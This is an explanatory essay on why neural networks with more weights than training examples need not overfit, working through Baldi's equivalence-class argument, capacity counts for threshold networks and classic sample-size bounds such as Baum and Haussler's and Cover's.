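# Why neural networks with more weights than training examples need not overfit: capacity, equivalence classes and generalisation

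## The rule that examples should outnumber weights

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many copies of one simple operation. Each copy, called a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a further number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function such as max(0, z), which turns negative sums into zero. The units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The designer fixes this arrangement, called the architecture, in advance, which leaves only the weights adjustable (biases count as weights here, and "parameter" means the same thing). A large network has millions or billions of weights. An old rule of statistics is that a model should have fewer parameters than there are examples to set them by. Many successful networks have far more, and researchers still disagree about why this does so little harm.

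Training sets a network's weights using examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the output that the network should give. An error function measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets, often as the sum of the squared differences. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how fast the error changes with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The training error is the error that remains on the training examples. The test error is the error on examples from the same source that were not used in training, and it is the one that matters to anyone using the network. Overfitting means fitting the training examples in a way that makes predictions on new examples worse.

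The usual safeguard is to hold some data back. Alwosheel, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2018), in *Is your dataset big enough?*, trained small networks on simulated choices. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% to decide how many units to use, and the remaining 15% for a final test.

### Counting equations

The rule comes from linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . Each training example supplies values for y and the x's, giving one linear equation in the unknown weights, so N training examples give N equations in W unknown weights. If N = W and the equations are independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others, they have exactly one solution. If N < W, the system has infinitely many solutions if it has any. If N > W, there is usually no exact solution, because measurements contain noise. Least squares then picks the weights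 with the smallest total squared error, and the noise in separate measurements partly cancels.

Pierre Baldi (2024), in *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization*, traces the rule to this algebra and to Legendre and Gauss's work on least squares. He points out that the same count holds for logistic regression, because the S-shaped function it applies to the weighted sum has an inverse, and applying that inverse to the targets gives linear equations again.

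A small example shows what statisticians feared. Suppose that the true relation is y = x, and that someone measures it at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 with an instrument whose errors happen to be +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5. The readings are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5. A straight line has two coefficients, and least squares gives y = 0.3 + 0.8x. This line misses every reading, but at x = 4 it predicts 3.5, close to the true value of 4. A cubic has four coefficients, as many as there are readings, and it can pass through all of them:

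y = 0.5 + x(x − 1) − ⅔x(x − 1)(x − 2)

At x = 4 this curve gives −3.5. The training error has fallen to zero and the prediction has become absurd, because the two extra coefficients went into fitting the instrument's errors. (Between the readings the damage is milder. At x = 0.5 the cubic gives 0 and the line 0.7, where the truth is 0.5.)

We can add a fifth coefficient, c, that multiplies x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). This term is zero at all four readings, so the curve fits them exactly whatever c is, but the prediction at x = 4 becomes −3.5 + 24c. The prediction is exactly right when c = 0.3125, and it is 236.5 when c = 10.

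The rule combines two claims, which this example separates. The first is a theorem that the data do not determine the weights when there are fewer independent equations than unknowns. The second is that weights the data leave undetermined will predict badly. This does not follow from the first, because how well the weights predict depends on which of the exact fits the fitting procedure returns. Baldi calls the rule valid for shallow learning (models with no units between input and output, known as hidden units) and completely wrong for deep learning. But he also notes in passing that linear regression, a shallow model, can work with more weights than examples given proper regularisation (a way of favouring certain solutions over others), so the rule does not always hold for shallow learning either.

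### Ten or fifty examples per weight

Practitioners specified how many training examples a network should have per weight. Baldi cites two recommendations, ten and fifty, and says that such arbitrary and widely different constants deserve suspicion. The suspicion is justified, but the two recommendations have quite different origins.

The figure of ten has a theorem near it. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks whose units output only +1 or −1. Let ε be the error rate that the user will tolerate on future examples, and U the number of units. They proved that if

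N ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32U/ε)

and some choice of weights classifies all but a fraction ε/2 of the training examples correctly, then the network will almost certainly misclassify no more than a fraction ε of future ones. Drop the constant and the logarithm, and N is about W/ε, which for an error rate of 10% means ten examples per weight. Baum and Haussler noted that the engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this as a rule of thumb and that it appeared to work fairly well. With the constant and the logarithm left in, a network of 100 units would need more than 3,000 examples per weight. They thought the 32 was certainly too high. But the theorem also promises a great deal, since it covers every weight setting that fits the data, however anyone found it, including the worst.

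They also proved a partial converse. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning algorithm that uses fewer than roughly W/ε examples will fail a fixed fraction of the time on some distributions of data. The proof uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model class can label in every possible way, which is at least about W for large networks of this kind. It also uses a data distribution chosen to make learning as hard as possible. Photographs and speech may be much easier to learn from, and the theorem doesn't establish how many examples they require.

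Baum and Haussler call the VC dimension a measure of "capacity". Other authors use that word for the number of functions an architecture can compute, or for the number of bits a trained model stores about its data. These are different quantities, so a result about one does not carry over to the others.

The figure of fifty is purely empirical. Alwosheel and colleagues simulated 1,000 respondents, each choosing ten times among three options, and varied how complicated the rule behind the choices was. They measured how much data a network needed to predict reliably, then checked the answer on real data. Their advice was for analysts of consumer and travel choices, who often have a few hundred or a few thousand observations, and there is no obvious reason for anyone else to follow it.

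Researchers doubted such numbers almost from the start. Turmon and Fine (1994), in *Sample Size Requirements for Feedforward Neural Networks*, observed that the existing estimates were orders of magnitude higher than practice indicated. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …* (1996), wrote that networks often did well with training sets considerably smaller than the number of weights. Baldi adds an example from ordinary statistics. An analyst who averages the predictions of many small models, each with fewer parameters than examples, has in effect built one large model that breaks the rule if there are enough small models, and this does not seem to have troubled statisticians much.

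### What counts as an example

People have also applied the rule to the brain, in an argument Baldi attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, among others. The human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections whose strengths act as weights, and a life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. At one training example per second, the brain gets one example for every 330,000 synapses. At a thousand per second, it gets one for every 330. People have concluded that the brain must be doing something special, or that most synapses must be hardwired. Baldi replies that these conclusions may be true, but the argument doesn't support them, because it applies a fact about shallow models to the brain, which is not shallow.

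Hinton did not always argue for hardwiring. Hinton (2005) started from about 10¹³ synapses and a few hundred million seconds of visual experience, and bet that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm that can use gradients. By his account, gradients supply millions of bits of information every second.

The gap is much smaller when counted in bits. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) estimates that the brain has 9 × 10¹³ synapses and that specifying them takes 4 × 10¹⁴ bits, a little over four bits each. The visual system can carry about 10⁷ bits per second. If redundancy makes the useful rate a hundred times lower, specifying every synapse would take 133 years, which is longer than a life but far less than 330 times longer. The paper describes the calculation as rough, and the difference comes partly from the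 smaller number of synapses and partly from the choice of unit.

So N can be a poor measure of how much a training set constrains a network. An example with ten numbers as its target supplies ten equations. A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, a label from 1,000 equally likely classes about ten bits (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10), and an image target may supply many thousands. N also depends on what we count as an example. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) is a target, and if each counts as an example, many such models have more training examples than weights.

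The ratio of training data to weights depends on what is counted, as the image classifier now known as AlexNet shows. A team at the University of Toronto trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It had 60 million weights, or fifty weights per example, the reverse of the recommended fifty examples per weight. Measured in bits, the labels supplied about a fifth of a bit per weight. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes each label as imposing "10 bits of constraint" and says this is too little to prevent considerable overfitting. The team therefore trained on shifted and mirrored crops of the photographs, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, and used dropout, which turns off a random half of the units in certain layers at each step. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for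 the runner-up.

This case offers evidence for both sides. The network had far too many weights by the old rule, yet it beat everything else. It also overfitted substantially when the team left out either the crops or the dropout, much as the old rule would suggest. Counting every crop as an example gives about forty examples per weight, which satisfies the rule, but the crops of one photograph share a label and are, as the team says, highly interdependent.

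### Two kinds of equivalence class

Baldi's own explanation of why few examples can be enough begins with the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with one hidden unit and two weights:

y = w₂ · max(0, w₁x)

The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1) all give 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. A function equivalence class consists of all the weight settings that give the same output on every possible input, so these three belong to the same class.

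Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 6. To fit it, w₁ must be positive and the product w₁w₂ must equal 6. Every setting that meets these conditions computes the same function, so the example determines the network's output for every input even though it doesn't determine the two weights. The equation-counting rule counts two unknowns here, but when w₁ is positive, only the product w₁w₂ affects predictions.

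If the target is 0 instead of 6, the setting (−1, 5) fits, since it gives 0 at x = 1. It gives 5 at x = −1. The setting (−5, 1) computes the same function. The setting (−1, 2) also fits the example but gives 2 at x = −1. All three settings belong to one training-set equivalence class, the set of weight settings that give the same outputs on the training inputs. They fall into two function equivalence classes, which fit the training data equally well.

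Baldi describes the settings within a class as equivalent "in terms of overall performance", which could cover either kind of class, though most of his worked examples concern whole functions. The difference matters because moving between settings within a function equivalence class changes no prediction, so it can neither cause nor cure overfitting. Overfitting happens when training reaches the right training-set class but, within it, a function that generalises poorly.

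He also offers a criterion in bits. If an architecture sorts its weight settings into E equivalence classes, selecting one takes log₂ E bits, and overfitting may occur when the training data supply fewer. For a classifier whose inputs are strings of n independent binary digits, he estimates that N examples supply about N × n bits. This looks too generous, because it counts the digits of the inputs. N yes-or-no labels can sort a collection of functions into at most 2ᴺ groups, so identifying one of E functions by its labels can take log₂ E examples, however long the inputs are. The data can still be compared with the number of classes, but the criterion requires more examples than his estimate implies.

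### The puzzle

When a network has many more weights than training examples, there are usually infinitely many weight settings that interpolate the training data, meaning they fit every example exactly. Some of these settings predict badly. One way to get such a setting is to add a large batch of wrongly labelled examples to the training set and fit those as well. Large networks can do this, since experimenters have trained them to fit labels assigned at random. The resulting weights still fit all the original examples but are close to useless on new ones. Yet when gradient descent starts from random weights and uses the original examples alone, it usually arrives at a setting that predicts well.

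Many of those infinitely many weight settings compute the same function, so they belong to the same function equivalence class. This removes part of the difficulty, and all of it in a network like the one with target 6, where only one function fits. When several functions fit, as in a network like the one with target 0, something other than the training data must favour the good ones: the architecture, the random starting point, or the path that gradient descent takes from it.

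## Networks in which a few examples settle many weights

Baldi argues against the old rule with a series of networks simple enough to solve on paper. In each, the number of weights can grow without limit while the training set stays fixed. Some of these networks are stronger evidence than others, and some of the counts need correcting.

### A chain of multipliers

The simplest network in Baldi has L layers with one linear unit in each. A linear unit multiplies its input by its weight and passes the result on unchanged. Without biases, the output is

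y = w_L · … · w₂ · w₁ · x = Px

where P is the product of all the weights. Write t for the target and E(·) for the average over the training examples. The mean squared error is then E(t²) − 2P·E(tx) + P²·E(x²), a parabola in P whose lowest point is at

P = E(tx)/E(x²)

With three weights and a single example, x = 2 and t = 12, E(tx) = 24 and E(x²) = 4, so the product P = w₁w₂w₃ must be 6. The settings (1, 2, 3), (6, 1, 1) and (−1, −2, 3) all fit the example exactly, and all predict 30 at x = 5. The exact fits form a two-dimensional surface, w₁w₂w₃ = 6, which is a single function equivalence class. With a thousand weights, the surface has 999 dimensions, and the network still computes 6x at every point on it.

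A million more examples of y = 6x would not shrink this surface. No amount of data can determine the three weights separately, so it makes no sense here to require enough examples to set each one.

The size of the surface does not make the chain safe. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) consider a single linear unit with D inputs and one training example in which every input is 1. The exact fits fill D − 1 dimensions. With three inputs and a target of 6, for instance, any weights that sum to 6 fit the example, and they form a two-dimensional surface, just as in the chain. But each point on this surface is a different function. For the input (1, 0, 0), the weights (1, 2, 3) predict 1 and the weights (6, 0, 0) predict 6.

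The data fix only the product of the weights in the chain, so the individual weights depend on where training starts and how it proceeds. *Learning in the Machine* (2016) shows that gradient descent with very small steps keeps the differences between the squared weights constant. Training from (1, 1, 1) therefore ends with all three weights at about 1.82, the cube root of 6, while training from (0.5, 1, 2) ends near (1.46, 1.70, 2.42).

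### Matrices in place of numbers

If every layer has n linear units, each layer multiplies its input by an n-by-n matrix. A network with L such layers has L·n² weights, but the product P of its matrices is itself only n-by-n. Baldi observes that n examples with linearly independent inputs are enough to determine P, because a linear map is fixed by its outputs on n independent vectors. With n = 100 and L = 10, a hundred examples determine the function computed by a network with 100,000 weights.

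That is a thousand weights per example, but depth accounts for only a factor of ten. Each target is a list of 100 numbers, so 100 examples give 10,000 equations, one for each entry of P. A single layer, which is ordinary linear regression with 100 outputs, has 10,000 weights and needs the same 100 examples, so it already has 100 weights per example.

Networks with a single output avoid this complication. Araya and colleagues prove that in a linear network with D inputs, one output and W weights, the weight settings that compute a given non-zero function form a surface of dimension W − D. Matching the function therefore imposes D conditions, regardless of the number of layers, and D examples with linearly independent inputs supply them. With fewer than D examples, the deep network is as undetermined as a single linear unit. The equation-counting rule therefore still holds for these networks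 if we count the entries of P, the product of the weight matrices, instead of the weights.

### A narrow middle layer

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Baldi's linear version has n inputs, a middle layer of m units with m smaller than n, and n outputs, so it has 2nm weights. It can't reproduce every input, because the m middle units confine its outputs to an m-dimensional subspace.

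Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, showed that such a network minimises its error by projecting each input at right angles onto the m-dimensional subspace closest to the data, which is principal component analysis. They also showed that the error has no other local minima. They noted that the weights are never unique. If B is the matrix into the middle layer and A the matrix out of it, then AC and C⁻¹B compute the same map for any invertible matrix C. They also remarked that one could partition the matrices into equivalence classes, so the central idea of the 2024 paper dates back to 1989.

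Baldi argues that m examples are enough for the autoencoder because m vectors specify a subspace, but m examples are enough only under a further condition. Suppose there are n = 2 inputs, m = 1 middle unit and a single example, (1, 0). For any number c, the network can send (a, b) to (a + cb, 0), which reproduces the example perfectly. Only c = 0 gives the orthogonal projection. With c = 10, for instance, the network sends (0, 1) to (10, 0). The 1989 uniqueness result requires an invertible covariance matrix, which takes at least n examples.

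If all future inputs lie in the same subspace as the m examples, c makes no difference and Baldi's count is right. Otherwise the count should be n. His conclusion still holds, because n is less than 2nm and adding more linear layers of width m or more can increase the number of weights without limit.

### Units that are not linear

Baldi's next chain has units that square their result. One unit gives y = w₁²x², and two give

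y = (w₂(w₁x)²)² = w₂²w₁⁴x⁴

The example x = 1, t = 16 requires w₂²w₁⁴ = 16, which (1, 4) and (2, 1) both satisfy. With L layers the output is Px^k, where k = 2^L and P cannot be negative. Least squares gives P = E(tx^k)/E(x^(2k)), or P = 0 if that ratio is negative. (The formula in the paper, with E(tx²) and E(x⁴), is right only for L = 1.)

One example again determines the function, but only because the architecture has already fixed the exponent. If the true function is 16x², a two-layer chain fits the example perfectly with 16x⁴, but at x = 2 it predicts 256 instead of 64. An extra layer here replaces the available functions with different ones, whereas in the linear chain it leaves them unchanged.

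The Boolean networks handle only zeros and ones, and each unit can compute any function of the layer below. A unit with n inputs needs a table of 2^n entries, one for each combination of input values, and Baldi counts each entry as a parameter. A network of L layers with n units each therefore has L·n·2^n parameters.

The overall map has 2^n possible inputs, so 2^n input–output pairs specify it. Each pair carries n bits, so the n·2^n that the paper gives as the number of examples is actually the number of bits. For n = 3, 8 examples carrying 24 bits specify the map, while a ten-layer network has 240 parameters.

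The corrected count favours Baldi's argument, since it makes the training set smaller still. But it also shows that the training set contains every possible input, which leaves no new examples to test the network on. If we leave out one of the eight inputs, all eight possible outputs for it are consistent with the other seven examples. The network has far more parameters than examples and doesn't generalise at all.

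The Boolean autoencoder has a similar weakness. Its m middle units have 2^m joint states, so it can store up to 2^m training examples without error, each under its own state. This interpolation does not determine how the network treats any other input. With more examples than states, the network has to group similar inputs. Baldi roughly estimates that 2^(m+1) examples, two per group, could define the groups if they are roughly spherical. For n = 10 and m = 3, that is 16 examples for 3,152 parameters. The estimate assumes that the two examples for each group lie at opposite ends of it.

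The threshold networks are the closest of these to practical ones. A threshold unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its weighted sum is above or below zero. In a chain of them with values +1 and −1 and no biases, each unit either copies its input or flips it, according to the sign of its weight. One example shows whether the number of flips is odd or even, and that settles the function. (Baldi treats the one-input Boolean chain in the same way, but a Boolean unit with no restrictions could also ignore its input and output a constant. The example 0 → 1 would then fit both "flip" and "always 1".)

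In wider threshold networks, extra layers can add functions, which undermines the argument. Consider a single threshold unit with two inputs and a bias, and three training examples:

(0, 0) → 0, (0, 1) → 1, (1, 0) → 1

A threshold unit with two inputs outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 for (0, 0) requires b < 0. Outputs of 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0) require w₂ + b ≥ 0 and w₁ + b ≥ 0. Adding these two inequalities and subtracting b from both sides gives w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0, so any unit that fits the three examples must output 1 for (1, 1). Adding a hidden layer of two threshold units raises the number of weights from three to nine. The larger network can also compute "exactly one of the two", which fits all three examples but gives 0 for (1, 1), so the examples no longer determine the prediction.

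Baldi and Vershynin (2019) make the same distinction in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*. Linear networks and unrestricted Boolean networks collapse to a single layer unless a middle layer is narrow enough to act as a bottleneck. For threshold networks, they prove that the number of functions the network can compute grows as layers are added.

### What follows from the counts

Baldi asks whether there is some fraction ε such that a network with W weights always needs at least εW training examples. There isn't, because one example is enough for a linear chain of any length, so the ratio of examples to weights can fall below any positive ε. This doesn't contradict Baum and Haussler's lower bound, which concerns threshold networks with one hidden layer, in which more weights let the network compute more functions.

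The constructions assume data without noise. If the instrument in the first example reads 13 where the true value is 12, training gives P = 6.5, and every prediction is off by a twelfth. Averaging over more examples reduces the error, and the number needed depends on the noise, not on L. In the matrix network, n noisy examples still determine P, but P fits all the noise, much as the cubic in the previous section did. With noisy data, the examples should therefore supply more equations than P has entries, though they still needn't outnumber the weights.

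The assumption that extra layers add no new functions matters more. It holds exactly for the linear and unrestricted Boolean networks without bottlenecks, but not for practical networks, whose designers add layers and units to compute more functions. When extra layers do add functions, several functions will usually fit the data, and the constructions give no reason to expect training to find a good one.

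### Why have the extra layers?

Baldi gives two reasons for using several layers even though a single weight of 6 does the same job. One is that a physical component, such as a synapse or a circuit element, may have a maximum strength. If no weight can exceed 2 in size, one layer cannot multiply by 6, but three can (2 × 2 × 1.5). This is a good reason for depth, though under such a limit the extra layers do let the network compute functions that one layer cannot.

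His other reason is that the volume of solutions grows with depth, which may make learning easier. The claim is hard to make precise, because the surface w₁w₂w₃ = 6 has infinite area. Menon and Yu (2025), in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network*, obtain finite volumes by keeping only balanced settings, in which neighbouring layers match in strength. In the chain, all weights then have the same absolute value. For P = 6 and three layers, four settings remain, with every weight at ±1.82 and an even number of minus signs, and each extra layer doubles the number of settings. In wider networks, the balanced settings form a surface whose dimension rises with depth, so comparing volumes across depths is like comparing a length with an area.

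A large set of solutions helps only if training reaches it. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied Baldi's chain. When the starting weights are drawn at random in a standard way (mean 0, variance 1), the number of steps gradient descent needs almost always grows exponentially with the number of layers. Under a normal distribution, the size of such a weight averages about 0.8, so the product of fifty averages about 0.00001 in size. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so it is also tiny, and training makes little progress. Shamir's experiments with 25-by-25 matrices showed that wider networks can have the same problem.

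Depth can also help. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) reports that replacing the weights of a linear regression with a product can speed up training considerably, even when this adds only one parameter. The regression penalised errors by a power higher than the square. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, explain how this can happen. When the weights start balanced and near zero, the extra layers amplify movement in directions that training has already taken, somewhat like momentum. Extra layers can therefore help or hinder training even when they don't let the network represent any new functions, and the volume of solutions doesn't predict which will happen.

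### Learning as communication

Baldi describes learning as communication, with the training data as the sender and the weights as the receiver. The idea goes back to *A Theory of Local Learning* (2015), in which Baldi and Sadowski asked how information about the targets, which appear only at the output, can reach a weight deep inside a network. Some channel has to carry it backwards. They rated learning algorithms by the number of bits about the gradient that this channel delivers to each weight, divided by the number of operations required. Backpropagation, the standard method, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output back, scored highest.

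Baldi and Vershynin then studied how much information training data can store in a network, rather than how the information reaches the weights. Weight settings that compute the same function can't be told apart by the network's inputs and outputs, so the data can store no more bits in the network than are needed to specify that function. Baldi's later criterion, also expressed in bits, uses the same reasoning.

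In a chain of 100 units that each copy or flip their input, it takes 100 bits to specify which units flip, but only one to specify whether the whole chain flips. Every prediction depends only on that one bit, so a single example is enough to settle it. The other 99 bits can come from the random starting point.

This explains why the network needs so little information from the data, but it doesn't guarantee that the information is worth learning. *Information-theoretic analysis …* addresses that second question.

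That paper, *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), bounds the gap between training error and error on new data. The bound depends on the mutual information between the training set and what the algorithm learns, which is how much one reveals about the other. It is tighter when the result depends less on the particular sample. In the noisy version of the first example, the chain learns from the reading of 13 that P is about 6, but it also fits the instrument's error, so P ends up at 6.5.

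## Capacity as the number of functions a network can compute

Baldi checks whether N × n is close to log₂ E, rather than whether N is close to W as in the old rule. Here N is the number of training examples, W is the number of weights, n is the number of binary digits in each input, and E is the number of function equivalence classes. Mathematicians have estimated log₂ E for networks of threshold units, so we can calculate whether Baldi's criterion requires fewer examples than the old rule.

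### What the inputs contribute

N × n counts the digits of the inputs, but only the labels rule functions out. If the process that picks the inputs is independent of the function, N labels of m bits each supply at most N × m bits of information about the function. Baldi's n should therefore be m, the number of output bits. The two counts are equal for a network with as many outputs as inputs, but for a yes-or-no classifier with 1,000 inputs, N × n is 1,000 times N × m.

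The argument fails if whoever picks the inputs already knows the function. The threshold unit in the previous section, with two inputs and a bias, can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs (all except "exactly one input is 1" and its opposite). Specifying one of the 14 takes log₂ 14 ≈ 3.8 bits, but three one-bit labels identified the function in that section because the three inputs happened to suit it. Six of the eight ways to label those same inputs don't determine the label of (1, 1).

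Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, found that distinguishing one function of a threshold unit with n binary inputs from all the others takes about 2n well-chosen examples, on average over all the functions. With n = 100, that means about 200 examples, whose labels provide 200 bits, although specifying the function takes about 9,476 bits. The remaining information comes from the choice of inputs. Baldi's estimate of 200 × 100 = 20,000 bits is more than enough to cover the 9,476 bits required.

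Ordinary training inputs are chosen without knowledge of the right weights. Identifying whichever function the unit computes then takes at least 9,476 yes-or-no labels, or about 94 for each of its 101 weights.

### Counting the functions

Baldi and Vershynin define the capacity of an architecture as the base-two logarithm of the number of different functions it can compute. This function-count capacity equals log₂ E when E counts function equivalence classes. They assume binary inputs and threshold units, which keeps the number of functions finite.

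Counting the functions a single unit can compute is a geometry problem. For any one input, the weight settings that make the weighted sum exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space of weights in two. The unit outputs 1 for that input if its weights lie on one side and 0 if they lie on the other. The 2ⁿ possible inputs give 2ⁿ hyperplanes, which cut the space into regions. Moving the weights within a region changes no output, and crossing a hyperplane changes the output for one input, so each region is one function equivalence class.

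With the bias included, the space has n + 1 dimensions. Writing C(a, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from a, the number of regions is at most

2 · [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)]

For n = 2 this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, as above. For large n the last term dominates and is close to 2^(n²)/n!, so the capacity is about n² − log₂(n!) + 1 bits. Mathematicians have known the upper bound since the 1960s, and Xie proved that the true count almost exactly matches it when n is large. A unit with n inputs therefore has a capacity of roughly n² bits, or about n bits for each of its n + 1 weights.

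For a network with n₁ inputs followed by layers of n₂, n₃, …, n_L units, Baldi and Vershynin give the capacity, up to a constant factor, as the sum over k from 1 to L − 1 of

min(n₁, …, n_k) · n_k · n_(k+1)

Each term in the sum covers the n_(k+1) units of one layer. A unit with n_k inputs could have a capacity of about n_k² bits. But if some earlier layer has only b units, with b smaller than n_k, that layer has at most 2ᵇ joint states, so the unit can receive at most 2ᵇ different patterns from layer k, however wide layer k is. Fewer patterns mean fewer hyperplanes, and the unit's capacity drops to at most b · n_k bits. Multiplying this by the number of units in the layer gives the term.

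The sum is an upper bound as long as every layer except the last has at least four units. The lower bound is harder to prove, because different settings of the hidden layers might produce the same overall function, as they do in linear networks. Baldi and Vershynin solve this by using a few of the inputs to select which hidden unit's value reaches the output, so that changing what any hidden unit computes changes the overall function. With n inputs, m hidden units and one output, the capacity is very nearly n²m bits when n is large and m isn't exponentially larger. For deeper networks, they prove only that the capacity is at least some fixed fraction of the sum, provided that no layer is too narrow.

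### The criterion on a wide network

A network with four layers of 100 units, counting the inputs as a layer, has three sets of connections with 10,000 weights each, so W is 30,000 (leaving out 300 biases). Each set contributes at most 100 × 100 × 100 bits, so the total is at most 3 million bits. Each example has a 100-bit label, so the criterion requires about 30,000 examples, the same as the number of weights.

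When no hidden layer is narrower than the input, the sum is n₁ times the number of weights. For these networks, Baldi's criterion as he wrote it becomes N × n₁ ≈ n₁ × W. Cancelling n₁ leaves N ≈ W, which is the rule he set out to refute.

A network with a single output unit needs far more examples to meet the criterion. Adding this unit on top of the four layers raises the number of weights to 30,100 and the upper bound to 3.01 million bits, but each example now supplies at most one bit. The criterion therefore requires about 3 million examples, or 100 per weight, which is twice the stricter of the two rules of thumb that Baldi ridicules.

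These figures use the upper bound, so the true capacity of this network could be lower. The lower bound would require layers of more than about 156 units here. The capacity of a network with one hidden layer is much less uncertain, because the formula is nearly exact when the number of inputs, n, is large. A network with n inputs, m hidden units and one output has about nm weights and a capacity of about n²m bits, so it takes about n yes-or-no labels per weight to match its capacity. The formula covers only threshold units, but Baldi and Vershynin conjecture that ReLUs, which compute max(0, z), behave in much the same way.

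The existence of equivalence classes doesn't by itself explain why wide networks need not overfit. A chain of a thousand units that each copy or flip their input has only two classes, and one example is enough to choose between them. A wide threshold network also has large classes, since reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, but it has so many classes that selecting one takes more bits than there are weights.

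### Narrow layers and structural regularisation

Layers narrower than the input lower the sum. Baldi and Vershynin observe that many deep networks in use have such layers, and infer that these networks don't need W independent examples. They think this partly explains why deep networks tend not to overfit. They call the effect structural regularisation because it comes from the architecture and doesn't depend on the training algorithm.

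The inference has a gap. A network with 1,000 inputs, 100 middle units and 1,000 outputs has 200,000 weights. The first set of connections contributes 100 million bits to the sum, and the second contributes 10 million. Dividing the total by the 1,000 bits in each label gives 110,000 examples, little more than half the number of weights.

But the narrow layer also limits how much the labels can convey. It passes on only 100 bits for each input, so N labels can supply at most 100N bits about the first set of connections, plus at most 10 million about the second. The first set alone accounts for about 99 million bits, so selecting one function takes at least 890,000 examples, more than four per weight.

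Baldi and Vershynin also show that, for a fixed number of units, shallow networks compute more functions than deep ones. With 100 inputs and 400 other units, two layers of 250 and 150 give an upper bound of 6.25 million bits, while four layers of 100 give 4 million. The deeper network computes fewer functions because it has fewer weights (40,000 compared with 62,500), and both bounds equal 100 bits per weight. When W is the same and no layer is narrower than the input, depth makes little difference to the number of functions, as their worked examples confirm.

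Baldi and Vershynin also claim that the functions of deep networks are "smoother and more sophisticated", which doesn't depend on the count. Suppose that the input is a pair of real numbers, or a point in a plane. Each threshold unit in the first hidden layer divides the plane along a line, and m lines cut it into at most (m² + m + 2)/2 regions, or 56 for ten units. The network's output is constant within each region, and no later layer can add a boundary. If a deep network has the same number of weights as a shallow one, its first layer is usually smaller, so it cuts the plane into fewer regions but can assign outputs to them in more complicated ways. That might suit real data well, but Baldi and Vershynin offer it as an intuitive picture and don't prove that it lowers the test error.

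The criterion is too strict in requiring enough data to determine the function exactly on all 2ⁿ inputs, when most users would be satisfied with a function that is right 99% of the time. It also assigns the same log₂ E bits to every function, as if all were equally likely. If training strongly favours certain functions, selecting one of those takes far fewer bits.

### Random labels on a single unit

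Researchers were studying approximate prediction long before Baldi wrote. One of the earliest results concerns a single threshold unit with W weights. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, asked how many of the 2ᴺ ways of labelling N points such a unit can produce. If the points are in general position (no special alignments), the answer is

2 · [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, W − 1)]

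With W = 3, the unit can produce 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 32 of the 64 labellings of six points, and 134 of the 4,096 labellings of twelve. The proportion is exactly one half whenever N = 2W. As W grows, the change around N = 2W becomes abrupt, so a unit with many weights can fit almost any random labelling of somewhat fewer than 2W points and almost none of somewhat more. Cover concluded that the unit has a capacity of two patterns per weight. The journal version, *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965), extended this result to curved boundaries with the same number of adjustable coefficients.

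The capacity of two patterns per weight is consistent with the n bits per weight in the function count. Cover counts the labellings of one limited set of points, whereas the function count covers all 2ⁿ possible inputs, and two functions that agree on the limited set can differ elsewhere.

Cover also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two weight settings that fit the training examples give it different labels. The probability that a new point is ambiguous is the number of labellings for W − 1 weights divided by the number for W weights. For three points and W = 3 it is 6/8, which matches the six labellings in the earlier example that leave the label of (1, 1) undetermined. For large W, nearly every new point is ambiguous until N reaches 2W. After that the probability falls as 1/(N/W − 1), to one half at three examples per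 weight and one ninth at ten. A threshold unit therefore needs about ten random examples per weight before the training examples determine the labels of roughly 90% of new points, which is close to the old rule of thumb.

However, Cover's labels are random. In practice, examples of the same category tend to lie close together, and training algorithms tend to put the boundary midway between the categories. Cover explicitly left out both tendencies. The data alone don't determine the label of an ambiguous point, but either tendency could still lead the unit to label it correctly.

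### From labellings to a sample size

Baum and Haussler's theorem in the first section applies the same kind of counting to whole networks. Their argument shows how to derive the required number of examples from a VC dimension, and why the result does not help when W is much larger than N.

Imagine a second sample of N examples alongside the training set. If a weight setting fits the training examples but has an error rate above ε, it will very probably make noticeably more mistakes on the second sample. Whether this happens depends only on how the network labels the 2N points, so infinitely many weight settings reduce to a finite number of labellings. For a network of U threshold units, there are at most (2eUN/W)^W of these, where e ≈ 2.718. For any one labelling, the chance that the mistakes fall so unevenly between the two samples is at most about e^(−εN/16). Multiplying the two, the chance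 that any weight setting fits the training data well and still has an error rate above ε is less than

8 · (2eUN/W)^W · e^(−εN/16)

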